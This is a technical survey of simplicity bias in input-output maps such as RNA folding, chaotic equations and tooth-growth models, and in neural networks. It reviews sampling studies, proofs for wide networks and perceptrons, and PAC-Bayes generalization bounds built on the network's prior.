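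They then measured how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. For 10,000 pairs from each dataset, they picked the simpler output, or guessed if the two were equally complex.

| Data | Pairs produced by random inputs | Pairs picked evenly from the list of outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Transducer | 79% | 63% |
| Time series | 81% | 80% |
| RNA, 35 bases | 78% | 71% |
| Polynomials | 82% | 73% |

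Random guessing would be right half the time. The right-hand column is too favourable for every set except the transducer, because the other lists contain only outputs that appeared in a sample and so omit many of the rarest.

Alaskandarani and Dingle argue that applications of algorithmic probability to the real world should by default expect simple outputs that are rare. A desktop computer can run any program, but if it is used to fold random RNA sequences, its outputs will follow the statistics of RNA folding. Output probabilities therefore depend on which programs a system actually runs, not on which ones it could run.

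Simple outputs can be rare, which matters more for some applications than others. The argument that evolution produces symmetric shapes because random mutations favour simple ones still holds, since it needs only the upper bound. Forecasting a time series by assuming that its simplest continuation is the likeliest becomes less reliable, because the system may rarely produce that continuation. Solomonoff's method of induction has the same problem when a simple hypothesis is rare, which weakens the case for preferring simpler hypotheses but does not remove it. The authors also ask whether the simple functions that neural networks favour are the same ones that occur in nature.

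### Complexity as a prior for a classifier

Later in 2022 Dingle and colleagues tried using the bound to estimate probabilities, taking P(x) ≈ 2^(−K̃(x)), with a = 1 and b = 0. They folded 10,000 random RNA sequences of 100 bases and reduced each structure to an outline that ignores the lengths of its stems and loops, such as [[][]] for two stems inside a third. After dropping the rarest outlines, they had 17 left, with frequencies from 0.13 to 31 per cent.

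The estimates correlated with the true frequencies on a logarithmic scale (r = 0.74). For sequences of 60 bases the correlation was 0.97, but there were only seven outlines. The estimates were too low overall, adding up to 0.11 instead of 1.

The team then trained a classifier to predict the outline from the sequence, using these estimates as its prior, or starting assumption. The classifier was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that begins with a default prediction and corrects it as data come in. The training sets were small and had equal numbers of sequences per outline where possible, so that the data would not reveal which outlines were common. The prior raised the share of correct answers for training sets of up to about 3,000 sequences, but made almost no difference to balanced accuracy, which gives every outline the same weight.

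With 170 training sequences, the classifier's gain came from assigning every test case, whatever its sequence, to the outline with the highest estimated probability. That outline has a true frequency of 14 per cent, so always choosing it beats random guessing among the 17 outlines, which is right 6 per cent of the time. The most common outline, at 31 per cent, ranked second in the estimates.

### Chaotic equations

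The five one-line equations with and without simplicity bias come from Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*. Most of the paper concerns the logistic map, which turns a number x between 0 and 1 into μx(1 − x) and repeats. The inputs are the starting x and μ, which lies between 0 and 4. Dingle and colleagues drew a million random pairs, discarded the first 50 values of each sequence and recorded whether each of the next 25 was at least 0.5.

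Some preference for simple strings was certain in advance. For μ up to 2, the sequence settles below 0.5 and gives 25 zeros, and for μ from 2 to about 3.3 it gives 25 ones. These two strings account for about 80 per cent of the inputs. The paper acknowledges this and treats the exponential decline across the remaining strings as the real finding.

They describe the default line, with a = 1 and b = 0, as agreeing remarkably well with the data, but their own fitted line is shallower. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the default slope is −0.30 and the fitted slope is −0.18, which corresponds to a ≈ 0.6. Part of the gap may come from sampling, since a million draws cannot measure probabilities below 10^(−6) and the line goes down to 3 × 10^(−8).

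Restricting μ weakened the bias. The fitted slope was −0.17 for μ between 3 and 4, and −0.04 for μ between 3.57 and 4, where chaotic sequences occur. At μ = 4, almost every starting value leads to chaos, the strings are about equally probable, and the slope was 0.02.

The Bernoulli map doubles x and drops the whole-number part. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, so the recorded string is a stretch of the starting value's digits. If those digits are random, every string is equally likely. The tent map is mathematically equivalent to the logistic map at μ = 4 and has no strong bias either. The Gauss map followed the predicted slope very closely but at a different height from the default. In the sine map, the upper edge of the points curved upwards at high complexity.

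The logistic map can also generate pseudorandom strings, which the well-behaved condition is meant to exclude. With μ = 4 and a starting value of 1/3, the sequence has a short description, but a compressor detects no pattern in it. Such strings would violate the bound if they were common, but no strong violations appeared. The authors caution that they have not proved any direct link between the observed patterns and algorithmic information theory.

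### From one biological form to another

In evolution, the question is often which form a mutation will produce from the present one. A conditional version of the bound addresses it:

P(x→y) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(y|x)−b).

Here P(x→y) is the probability that a random mutation turns form x into form y, and K̃(y|x) estimates how much information is needed to describe y when x is known. K̃(y|x) is the complexity of the two strings joined together, estimated by compression, minus the complexity of x alone. This difference is small if y is simple or resembles x, so only such forms can be likely. Since x resembles itself most, the bound also allows mutations that leave x unchanged to be likely.

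An earlier paper derived this bound and tested it on RNA and protein secondary structures. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* (Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues, 2025) tests it on harder cases, including a model that simulates the growth of ringed seal teeth from more than twenty parameters. The paper measures a tooth's complexity by counting either its cusps or the patches of its surface that each face a single direction.

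They set three requirements, each stricter than the last. The probability must fall as conditional complexity rises, the upper edge of the points must be roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and that line must have the predicted slope. The table gives the percentage of starting forms that met each requirement and all earlier ones, calculated by multiplying the paper's success rates.

| Map | Probability falls | Straight upper edge | Predicted slope |
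|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth, by cusps | 92 | 92 | 84 |
| Teeth, by patches | 92 | 76 | 51 |
| Circadian rhythm | 95 | 75 | 47 |
| Random matrix | 88 | 48 | 32 |
| Lattice proteins | 49 | 23 | 22 |
| Tile shapes | 39 | 11 | 3 |

The figures in the last column are the least reliable. For teeth, the paper's text gives lower success rates for the slope than its tables do, 57 per cent by cusps and 34 per cent by patches. For the circadian model, the rate drops to 14 per cent if one weights each starting form by the number of parameter settings that produce it.

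The lattice proteins are chains of 25 units, each either water-repelling or not, that fold on a flat grid. The authors expected simplicity bias under random sampling but found none. The probabilities varied by only a factor of 10 to 100, so there was little bias of any kind. A second version with 36 units gave similar results. Many of the statistical tests for mutations succeeded, but the authors distrust them because the points formed two separate clusters, and a line can fit two clusters well even when there is no steady decline.

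The random matrix map, here of size 15 × 15 with entries of −1, 0 or 1, again had no simplicity bias for random inputs. It did have conditional simplicity bias, although the correlation was weak. The paper points out that the matrix has only 225 entries, whereas a map that assigned a random output to each of the 2^15 inputs would take nearly 500,000 bits to describe. The map is therefore far from arbitrary. Flipping one input bit changes each of the 15 sums by at most 1, so only sums close to zero can change sign, and the new output usually resembles the old one.

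## 2018 and 2019: the same bias found in neural networks

A neural network can also be treated as an input-output map, with its weights as the input and the function it computes as the output. In 2018 Camargo and Louis, who had derived the original bound with one other researcher, worked with Guillermo Valle Pérez to apply it to networks. They wanted to explain a result that had undermined the usual account of why networks generalize.

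### Networks that can memorize

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the training labels of CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with random ones. Random labels have no connection to the photographs, so a network can fit the training set only by memorizing it. Several standard networks did so almost perfectly with no change to the training settings, and training took longer only by a small constant factor.

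| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, guessing gives 10 per cent accuracy. The figures are for networks trained without the usual precautions against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights. Adding two of these precautions raised Inception's test accuracy on the true labels from 85.75 to 89.05 per cent, so most of the generalization happens without them.

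Learning theory traditionally explained good generalization by limits on which functions a model can represent. If a model can represent only a few functions and one of them fits a large training set, the fit is unlikely to be due to chance. One measure of these limits, Rademacher complexity, is how well the model's best-fitting function can match random yes/no labels, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang and colleagues point out that this value must be close to 1 for networks like theirs, so the theory guarantees nothing about their test error.

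The experiment also rules out any explanation that depends only on the network and the training procedure, because both were the same for the true and the random labels, but the network generalized only with the true ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still starts from the same puzzle, that the learning algorithm has no simple class of models and yet generalizes well.

A preference for simple functions could explain both outcomes. When the labels follow a pattern, the network finds a simple function that fits them. Only a complex function can fit random labels, so the network learns one that is useless on new photographs.

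Researchers had looked for simple neural networks before. Schmidhuber (1997), in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability*, argued that earlier methods for finding them used weaker measures of simplicity than those based on Kolmogorov complexity and algorithmic probability. *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, by Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber, describes earlier work that encoded networks in a universal programming language and used a search related to Levin's to quickly find low-complexity networks that generalized very well. The preference for simplicity in that work came from the search, whereas the Oxford group proposed that ordinary networks already have such a preference.

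### The parameter-function map

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) defines the parameter-function map, which sends each weight setting θ in Θ to the function f_θ in F that the network computes with those weights. Here Θ is the set of possible weight settings and F is the set of functions the network can compute. For a network with n yes/no inputs and one yes/no answer, each function can be written as a string of 2^n bits, as in the eight-bit example.

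They then argue that this map meets the five conditions of the 2018 bound, starting with limited complexity. A program for the map has to read a list of weights, place them in the layers, run the network on every input and print the answers. The weights are not part of the program, because they are what the map takes as input. As n grows, the only parts of the program that get longer are numbers such as n and the layer sizes, and writing these down takes a number of bits proportional to log n. A typical function, by the counting argument, takes about 2^n bits. With n = 20, the number n takes 5 bits and a typical function takes about a million. (The paper's appendix gives 2^(2^n) bits, which is the number of functions and not the length of one.)

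This comparison applies to large n, but the sampled network has n = 7. A typical function then takes 128 bits to describe, the length of 16 characters of text, and an ordinary program that evaluates a neural network is much longer than that. The first condition therefore holds for large networks but gives little assurance for this small one.

Redundancy is easier to check. The sampled network has 2,001 parameters, including the constant added at each unit. At 32 bits each, they have 2^64,032 possible settings, which produce at most 2^128 functions. The number of functions is large, as the finite-size condition requires, and the network is nonlinear.

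Valle Pérez and colleagues call the last condition, that the map should not produce mostly pseudorandom outputs, perhaps the least understood of the five. Their main evidence for it is that no function in their sample had both a high probability and a high Lempel-Ziv complexity. But the bound also predicts this, so the observation gives no independent reason to expect the bound to hold.

Since the five conditions do not guarantee bias, the evidence for it had to come from sampling.

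### Ten billion random networks

The network has seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. Each hidden unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces a negative sum with zero. Seven inputs have 2^7 = 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible functions, and a check showed that the network can compute almost all of them. Each trial drew the weights at random, ran the network on all 128 combinations and recorded the resulting string of outputs. The experiment used up to 10^10 trials.

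If all functions were equally likely, the chance that even two of the ten billion draws gave the same function would be less than one in 10^18. In fact some functions came up again and again. When the authors ranked the functions from most to least frequent, the probability of the function at rank r closely followed

P(r) = 1 / (r × ln N_O),

where N_O = 2^128 is the number of functions. This is a form of Zipf's law, best known from the frequencies of words in a text. Nothing in the formula is fitted. The logarithm only makes the probabilities add up to one, since the sum of 1/r over N_O ranks is about ln N_O.

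Here ln(2^128) is 88.7, so the top function should have a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1 per cent. The function at rank 1,000 should have a probability of about 0.001 per cent, and the last one about 3 × 10^(−41), some 39 orders of magnitude below the top function. Changing the distribution of the random weights made very little difference to the curve.

One would expect this shape if each additional bit of complexity halved a function's probability. About 2^K functions have a complexity of up to K bits, so the function at rank r has a complexity of about log₂ r bits and a probability roughly proportional to 2^(−log₂ r), which is 1/r.

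Most of the curve is an extrapolation, however. A function has to come up perhaps ten times in ten billion samples before its frequency is a meaningful estimate of its probability. By the formula, only about the ten million most probable functions do, out of 3.4 × 10^38. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, including Valle Pérez and Louis, gave a reason for caution in a 2019 follow-up, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They sampled a perceptron, a single-unit network, with five inputs, which is small enough for sampling to find every function it can compute. Its least probable functions departed from the power law.

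If the law held at every rank, half of all random networks would compute functions ranked beyond about 10^19, each very rare.

The ranking shows that the map is biased but not which functions it favours, so Valle Pérez and colleagues plotted the functions' frequencies in 10^8 draws against their Lempel-Ziv complexity. They left out functions that had come up only once, because their frequencies are unreliable. All the high-probability functions were simple, and the simplicity bias bound was consistent with the data.

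The points on this plot run from about 1 per cent down to 2 × 10^(−8), or about 19 halvings, while the full range under Zipf's law would be 128. The plot is therefore good evidence about the most probable functions, which matter most if training tends to find them, but it doesn't cover the great majority of functions.

Two other measures of a function's complexity gave similar results to Lempel-Ziv complexity. One was the size of a short logical formula for the function, and the other was how often its answer changes when one or two inputs change. In networks with two to eight hidden layers, adding layers shifted the sample towards simpler functions.

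Valle Pérez and colleagues also argue that adding weights to an already large network does not cause overfitting. Once a network can compute all N_O functions, more weights leave N_O unchanged. By the formula, the probabilities should then hardly change either, so complex functions should not become more probable.

### Simple and complex targets

A bias towards simple functions should make simple functions easier for a network to learn and complex ones harder. To test this, the researchers generated target functions by giving the same network random weights. They then trained fresh networks on a sample of each target's outputs and measured the error on the rest, averaging over 500 runs with different starting weights and training sets. Ordinary SGD often failed to fit the training data completely, so they used a variant that selects the worst-fitted examples more often.

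The networks' error rose with the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the target. On completely random targets, the networks did no better than guessing, and sometimes worse. This is unavoidable for some targets, because no learning method can beat guessing on unseen inputs on average over all possible functions.

Part of the effect could have come from class imbalance rather than complexity. A function that outputs no for almost every input is simple, and a network that also outputs no for almost every input will have low error on it. A second test therefore used targets that output yes for exactly half of the inputs, and a smaller network with 20 units in each hidden layer. The error still varied between targets and still rose with complexity.

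These experiments explain good generalization on photographs or speech only if the true rule there is also simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues regard this as likely, because real data have a lot of structure, but they did not measure it. Their explanation also assumes that SGD finds functions roughly in proportion to their probability under random weights. They tested this assumption on the same small network and used it to derive limits on test error.

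### A thousand photographs

There are too many possible functions on photographs to list, so for a larger test the researchers considered only the labels a network gives to 1,000 random images from CIFAR10. With yes-or-no labels, there are 2^1,000 possible labellings, or about 10^301. The researchers drew 250 sets of random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image.

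No labelling would come up twice in 250 draws, so the authors could not estimate probabilities by counting. They instead used a known result about very wide networks. The output of such a network is a sum of many random contributions, so it follows a bell curve over random draws of the weights. The outputs for several images together follow a joint bell curve, called a Gaussian process, whose correlations can be calculated from the architecture. The probability of a labelling is then the probability that all 1,000 outputs have the signs it specifies, which the authors could compute approximately.

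They checked this method on a fully connected network that labelled ten images of handwritten digits, a problem small enough to measure frequencies by counting. Over 10^7 draws, the frequencies from the real network agreed very closely with those from the Gaussian process.

They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the fraction of images whose label from the network can be changed by slightly altering the image. Labellings with a lower ratio had higher probabilities, and the correlation was strong.

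This is weaker evidence than the seven-input experiment. The probabilities are calculated, there are only 250 points, and the complexity measure tracks smoothness, which neither implies a short description nor follows from one.

### A proof for wide networks

All this evidence came from sampling. Two groups soon gave proofs that don't use algorithmic information theory, each for a different and narrower kind of simplicity.

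De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, asked how many input bits one must flip to change a network's output. They considered deep networks that map a string of n bits to yes or no, with weights drawn from normal distributions. They treated the networks as Gaussian processes, which is exact only for infinitely wide layers.

Their first theorem is about the nearest input with the opposite answer. For large n and ReLU units, its average distance from any given input is at least

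√(n / (2π ln n))

flipped bits. For a black-and-white image of 784 pixels, this is about 4.3. The second theorem is about flipping bits in random order. The average number of flips before the answer changes is at least a constant times n. A rough calculation puts this constant at no less than 1/4, and simulations put it at about 1/3, which is around 260 pixels for the same image. If one instead picks a function uniformly from all possible functions, the averages are one flip and two flips.

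The reason is that flipping a single input bit hardly changes the output. If the network's output, before it is turned into a yes or no, is scaled to have a typical size of 1, one flip changes it by a random amount with variance at most about 4/n. If successive changes are roughly independent, h random flips give a variance of 4h/n, so the total change becomes as large as the output itself after about n/4 flips. Choosing the bits carefully takes fewer flips, because the best of the n possible flips changes the output more than a random one does.

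In networks with two hidden layers, the measured constant in the first formula was 0.405, against a predicted 0.399. The agreement started at about 100 input bits. De Palma and colleagues also trained networks to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits. For random strings of 784 bits, the distance to the nearest input with the opposite answer stayed close to 4.3 after training. The distance averaged 10.5 for test images the networks classified correctly and 2.3 for those they got wrong.

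The theorems also hold for other kinds of unit, but the constants can be much smaller. With tanh, an S-shaped function that some networks use instead of ReLU, the first constant can shrink exponentially with the number of layers.

De Palma and colleagues prove that a random wide network usually computes a function that is insensitive to small changes in its input, and they say that their results settle the conjecture of a bias towards simple functions. They add that all insensitive functions of this kind have low Kolmogorov complexity, but that some functions of low complexity are sensitive. The parity function, which computes whether the number of 1s in the string is odd, has a very short program, yet flipping any single bit changes its output. By their theorem its probability is exponentially small in n, so it is another simple output with a low probability. The theorems do not show that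 probability halves with each additional bit of complexity.

### A proof for a single unit

Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity by the balance of yes and no outputs. Let T be the number of the 2^n inputs for which a function outputs yes, and let p = T/2^n. The function's entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p). It is 0 if the output is always the same and 1 if exactly half of the outputs are yes.

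Their main theorem is about a perceptron that reads n bits, each 0 or 1, and answers yes if the weighted sum of the bits, with no added constant, is above zero. The theorem requires each weight to be as likely positive as negative, whatever its size, as with the usual normal distribution centred on zero. Then T takes each value from 0 to 2^n − 1 with the same probability, 2^(−n).

The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. With two weights of sizes 1 and 2, there are four ways to choose the signs:

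| Weights | Input 00 | Input 10 | Input 01 | Input 11 | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| −1, 2 | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 1, −2 | no | yes | no | no | 1 |
| −1, −2 | no | no | no | no | 0 |

Mingard and colleagues prove that each choice of signs gives a different T, for any n and almost any sizes. The 2^n sign choices are equally likely, so the 2^n values of T are too.

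The bias follows because some values of T are shared by many more functions than others. With five inputs, each value of T has a probability of 1/32. Only the function that always outputs no has T = 0, so its probability is 1/32, or 3.1 per cent. At least 370 of the functions that the perceptron can compute have T = 16, so their average probability is less than 0.01 per cent. By contrast, a function picked uniformly from all possible functions almost always has T near the middle. With seven inputs, the chance that such a function outputs yes for 12 or fewer of the 128 input combinations is below 10^(−21), compared with 10 per cent for a random perceptron.

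Low-entropy functions are also simple in the ordinary sense, because one can describe them by listing the few inputs whose output differs from the rest. Mingard and colleagues use this to show that a random perceptron is much more likely to have a short logical formula than a function picked uniformly. Their theorem proves the bias that the 2018 argument assumes, but only for one very small kind of network.

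Many simple functions have high entropy, though, and the theorem does not distinguish them from complex ones. The function 0101…, which copies its last input, has T = 2^(n−1) and the highest possible entropy. With five inputs and normally distributed weights, it came up about ten times as often as the average function with the same T. With uniformly distributed weights, the factor was about three. This preference for low Lempel-Ziv complexity within an entropy class depends on the weight distribution, and the evidence for it is mostly empirical. The group's later summary, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), also treats it as an addition to the entropy result.

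A second theorem extends the bias towards low entropy to deeper networks. In the limit of infinitely wide ReLU layers, and for any set of inputs, adding a layer never raises the average entropy of the functions that random weights produce. The average falls if at least two of the inputs are not perfectly correlated. If the units have added constants, the theorem also requires that these vary enough or that the network already has enough layers. The theorem holds because each ReLU layer makes the network's internal responses to different inputs more alike, so its answers agree more often. In the limit of infinitely many layers, the network gives the same answer to every input.

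Mingard and colleagues found one exception to the bias towards low entropy in their experiments. If each input is a string of −1s and 1s instead of 0s and 1s, every input has an opposite, and a perceptron without an added constant gives opposite outputs for the two. It therefore gives each output for exactly half of the inputs. The bias towards low entropy returned when they added ReLU layers or a constant with large enough variance.

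Other researchers had reported that a network with S-shaped units lost its bias as its depth increased. Mingard and colleagues traced this to large random weights, which make the responses to different inputs less alike at each layer. In their tests with tanh units, adding layers either removed the bias or made the network compute almost only constant functions, depending on the size of the random weights and constants.

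## 2018 to 2024: from the bias to limits on test error

A preference for simple functions makes good generalization plausible but gives no figure for the test error. In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues obtained an upper limit on the generalization error by using P(f) as the prior in a PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Such a bound holds for all but a small fraction of possible training sets, and it is low when the prior gives the training labels a high probability.

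### How a prior limits the error

Suppose a function gets 10 per cent of inputs wrong. The chance that it answers all 1,000 random examples correctly is 0.9^1,000, or about 10^(−46). So if someone chooses a single function before seeing the examples and it fits all 1,000, its error is almost certainly below 10 per cent.

A training algorithm picks its function after seeing the examples, which weakens the argument. With a million candidates, the chance that at least one bad one fits the examples is still at most a million times 10^(−46). With 2^1,000 candidates, enough for every possible labelling of 1,000 images, the same calculation gives a number far above 1, which doesn't limit the probability.

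A prior gets around this by treating the candidates unequally. Let δ be the total risk of failure that we accept, and give each function f a share δP(f) of it. A function with error ε fits m random examples with probability (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). Setting this equal to the function's share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits the training set satisfies

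ε(f) ≤ [ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the limit on error is 7 per cent for a function with a prior probability of 2^(−100) and 70 per cent for one with a prior probability of 2^(−1,000). Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, compare choosing a prior to betting on which functions the algorithm will find. The limit is lower than the textbook one if the bet is right and higher if it is wrong.

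This formula is hard to use for photographs, because nobody can compute the prior probability of one complete function. It also treats two functions that differ on a single image as unrelated. David McAllester's PAC-Bayes theorems of the late 1990s avoid both problems by pooling all the functions that fit. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a version that John Langford and Matthias Seeger had tightened in 2001. If the network can always fit the training set exactly (the "realizable" case), then with probability at least 1 − δ

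−ln(1−ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m−1).

- S is the training set, and m is the number of examples in it, drawn independently from one source.
- P(S) is the marginal likelihood, the probability that random weights fit all of S.
- ε is the average generalization error of functions drawn from the posterior.
- δ is the accepted chance that S is an unrepresentative sample for which the limit fails.

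Every quantity on the right-hand side can be obtained without a test set. The formula applies to a network trained by SGD only if SGD finds functions with about the same probabilities that the posterior assigns them, which the paper assumes.

P(S) is the probability that a random network gets the first label right, times the probability that a network with the first label right also gets the second right, and so on through the training set. It therefore measures how well the prior matches the data. If each new label had a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, P(S) would be 0.9^m and the limit on the error would be just over 10 per cent. If the earlier labels did not help to predict the next, and each had a probability of 0.5, the limit would be just over 50 per cent.

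For random labels like those of Zhang and colleagues, P(S) is much smaller than for true labels, so the limit on the error is higher. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* stresses that any explanation based on simplicity must still show that the preference for simple functions is good. P(S) measures this for one dataset at a time but doesn't explain why the value is high.

### Estimating P(S) with a Gaussian process

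To estimate P(S) for thousands of images, Valle Pérez and colleagues treated the network as a Gaussian process, as they had for the 1,000 photographs.

The joint bell curve of the outputs depends only on the covariance k(x, x′) between the outputs for each pair of images x and x′. In a fully connected ReLU network, one can compute k layer by layer:

k_new(x, x′) = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) × √(k(x,x) k(x′,x′)) × [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ].

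Here θ is the angle whose cosine is the correlation between the two outputs at the previous layer. The constants σ_w² and σ_b² set the variances of the random weights and of the constants added at each unit. With σ_b = 0, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.61 after one layer, so the layer makes the outputs for two images more alike.

Suppose the final outputs for two photographs have a correlation of 0.9, and a positive output means yes. The probability that both outputs have the same sign is 1 − arccos(0.9)/π, or 0.86. If both correct labels are yes, P(S) is therefore 0.43, compared with 0.25 for coin tosses. If they are yes and no, P(S) is only 0.07. This prior favors giving similar photographs the same label, so P(S) is higher when the correct labels follow that pattern.

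No exact formula exists for the probability that 10,000 correlated outputs all have the correct sign, so the paper estimates it with expectation propagation. This standard method replaces each yes/no requirement with a bell curve and adjusts the curves until they are consistent with one another.

On ten images, the method's results correlated with frequencies from real networks, though it appeared to overestimate probabilities. On 1,000 images, its values of ln P(S) differed from those of a cruder approximation by less than about 10 per cent. Overestimating P(S) makes the limit on the error too low, so limits calculated this way are estimates rather than guarantees.

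### Ten thousand images

The team turned each dataset into a two-class problem by giving the first five classes one label and the rest another. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing in the same format as the MNIST digits. They trained the networks on 10,000 images to zero training error and averaged the test error over eight random starts. The last column of the table is calculated backwards from the published bound with δ = 0.05, and any other usual value of δ would change it by only a few units.

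| Data | Network | Test error | Bound | Implied ln(1/P(S)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 0.023 | 0.134 | 1,430 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 0.031 | 0.169 | 1,840 |
| Fashion-MNIST | convolutional | 0.071 | 0.175 | 1,910 |
| Fashion-MNIST | fully connected | 0.070 | 0.188 | 2,070 |
| CIFAR10 | convolutional | 0.320 | 0.485 | 6,620 |
| CIFAR10 | fully connected | 0.341 | 0.518 | 7,280 |

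For the convolutional network on MNIST, −ln(1 − 0.134) is 0.144. Multiplying by 9,999 and subtracting ln(2m/δ), which is about 13, leaves 1,430 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so the network's prior gives the MNIST labels a probability of about 10^(−620). Under a uniform prior, each label would contribute ln 2 nats, for a total of 6,931 nats and a probability of about 10^(−3,010). The higher probability under the network's prior lowers the limit on the error from 0.50 to 0.134.

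The limits are still loose. On MNIST, the convolutional network's bound is almost six times its true error. On CIFAR10, both bounds are close to 0.5, the error rate of random guessing. The fully connected network's bound of 0.518 is worse than guessing, although the network got two-thirds of the test images right.

In the last column, the fully connected network's prior gives the true CIFAR10 labels a lower probability than coin tosses would. Its final error can still be well below 0.5, because P(S) heavily penalizes confident mistakes, including those made after only a few examples, while the test error counts only how often the finished network is wrong. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) accepts that a higher marginal likelihood gives a stronger formal guarantee, but finds only a limited connection between the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks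 and how well those networks generalize.

The bounds' trends are more impressive than their values. The bounds are much higher for CIFAR10 than for the other two datasets, and slightly lower for MNIST than for fashion-MNIST. When the team randomized a growing share of the labels, as Zhang and colleagues had done, the true error and the bound rose together on all three datasets, while P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude.

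The bound's ranking of datasets depends partly on the choice of σ_w and σ_b, which were both set to 10 for the fully connected network. With a weight variance of 1, the bound was higher for MNIST than for fashion-MNIST, the reverse of the order of their test errors. In theory, trying k variances and keeping the best increases the bound only slightly, because it adds just ln k to the numerator.

More seriously, nobody knows which variance corresponds to SGD. When the team measured the weights of trained networks, the variances were about ten times smaller than those in the calculation, and using them pushed every bound above 50 per cent. The team points out that the variance after training need not be that of the best-matching prior. But they also acknowledge that SGD may favour good solutions more strongly than random weights do, and suggest that this is one of the main sources of error in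 their approach.

### The 2020 version

The 2018 formula limits the average error over the posterior, so a few very bad functions could go unnoticed. Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version for a single function drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and at least 1 − γ over the draw,

−ln(1−ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m−1).

Setting γ to one in a million adds 14 to the numerator, which raises the limit by about a tenth of a percentage point when m is 10,000. This leaves some room for SGD to differ from the posterior. If SGD is at most 1,000 times as likely as the posterior to produce any given function, its chance of finding one whose test error exceeds the limit is at most 1,000γ. Dividing γ by 1,000 to offset this adds only another ln 1,000, or about 7, to the numerator.

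Most earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for networks used distributions over weights, centred on the trained solution. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the penalty for moving from prior to posterior is never larger when the distributions are over functions instead. One reason it can be much smaller is that swapping two hidden units leaves the function unchanged. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, so every solution has that many copies in weight space, and a distribution centred on one copy leaves out the others. This can add ln(512!), about 2,690 nats, to the numerator, which is more than the entire numerator of about 1,440 for the convolutional network on MNIST.

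They also prove that if the error follows a power law, as it often does in experiments, the bound shrinks at the same rate as the error. Suppose the average error after m examples is close to b × m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Each new example adds roughly the current error to ln(1/P(S)), so the total after m examples is about b × m^(1−α)/(1−α). Dividing by m gives the bound, which for large m is about 1/(1−α) times the true error, or twice the error if α is 0.5. A steeper learning curve makes the bound looser, which may be why it was so much looser on MNIST than on CIFAR10 in 2018.

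The theorem assumes that the posterior's chance of being wrong on a new example always stays below some fixed number less than 1. The exact factor 1/(1−α) also requires that this chance vary little; otherwise the factor is an unknown constant.

Valle-Pérez and Louis then ran more than 1,000 experiments with 19 architectures on five image datasets, again with two-class labels and zero training error. The bound followed the learning curves across the architectures, and its estimated exponents correlated well with the measured ones. It reproduced the unusual exponent of the fully connected network. It also correctly predicted that a convolutional network would do better with average pooling than with max pooling (two ways of summarizing neighbouring values), and worst without pooling. However, differences among modern architectures were small, and Valle-Pérez and Louis could not tell whether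 the remaining mismatches came from SGD or from their approximations.

The bound is the same for every optimizer, because it depends only on the prior and the data. It also cannot capture the effect of width, because the Gaussian process describes infinitely wide layers. The amount of computation grows with the cube of m, which makes training sets much larger than 100,000 examples impractical.

### Guessing until something fits

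A numerical estimate of P(S) shows that a prior suits a dataset but not why it does. Proving a guarantee on test error requires a lower limit on the probability that random weights give the right function. The simplicity bias bound cannot provide one because it is an upper limit.

Two papers from 2024 derive lower limits for particular kinds of model. Both analyse Guess-and-Check, which draws random weights until they fit the training set and so samples exactly from the posterior.

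Let p be the probability that a random draw computes the target function exactly. The target always fits the data, so P(S) is at least p. Draws that have an error above ε but fit by luck have a combined probability of at most e^(−εm), averaged over training sets. Guess-and-Check returns the first draw that fits, so its chance of returning a bad one is at most e^(−εm)/p. This is below δ once

m ≥ [ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / ε.

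If p is 2^(−1,000), about 13,900 examples are enough for an error of at most 5 per cent with δ = 0.05. The formula does not include the number of weights. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain the idea behind both papers by counting guesses. Guess-and-Check needs about 1/p tries, so it in effect chooses from a list of that many functions, and in learning theory the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

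Berchenko's *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning* (2024) applied the argument to random trees of AND and OR gates that read n yes/no inputs. If the smallest tree for the target has L gates, then p is at least (1/4) × (8n)^(−L), by an earlier theorem. The number of examples needed then grows in proportion to L × ln n, however large the random trees are.

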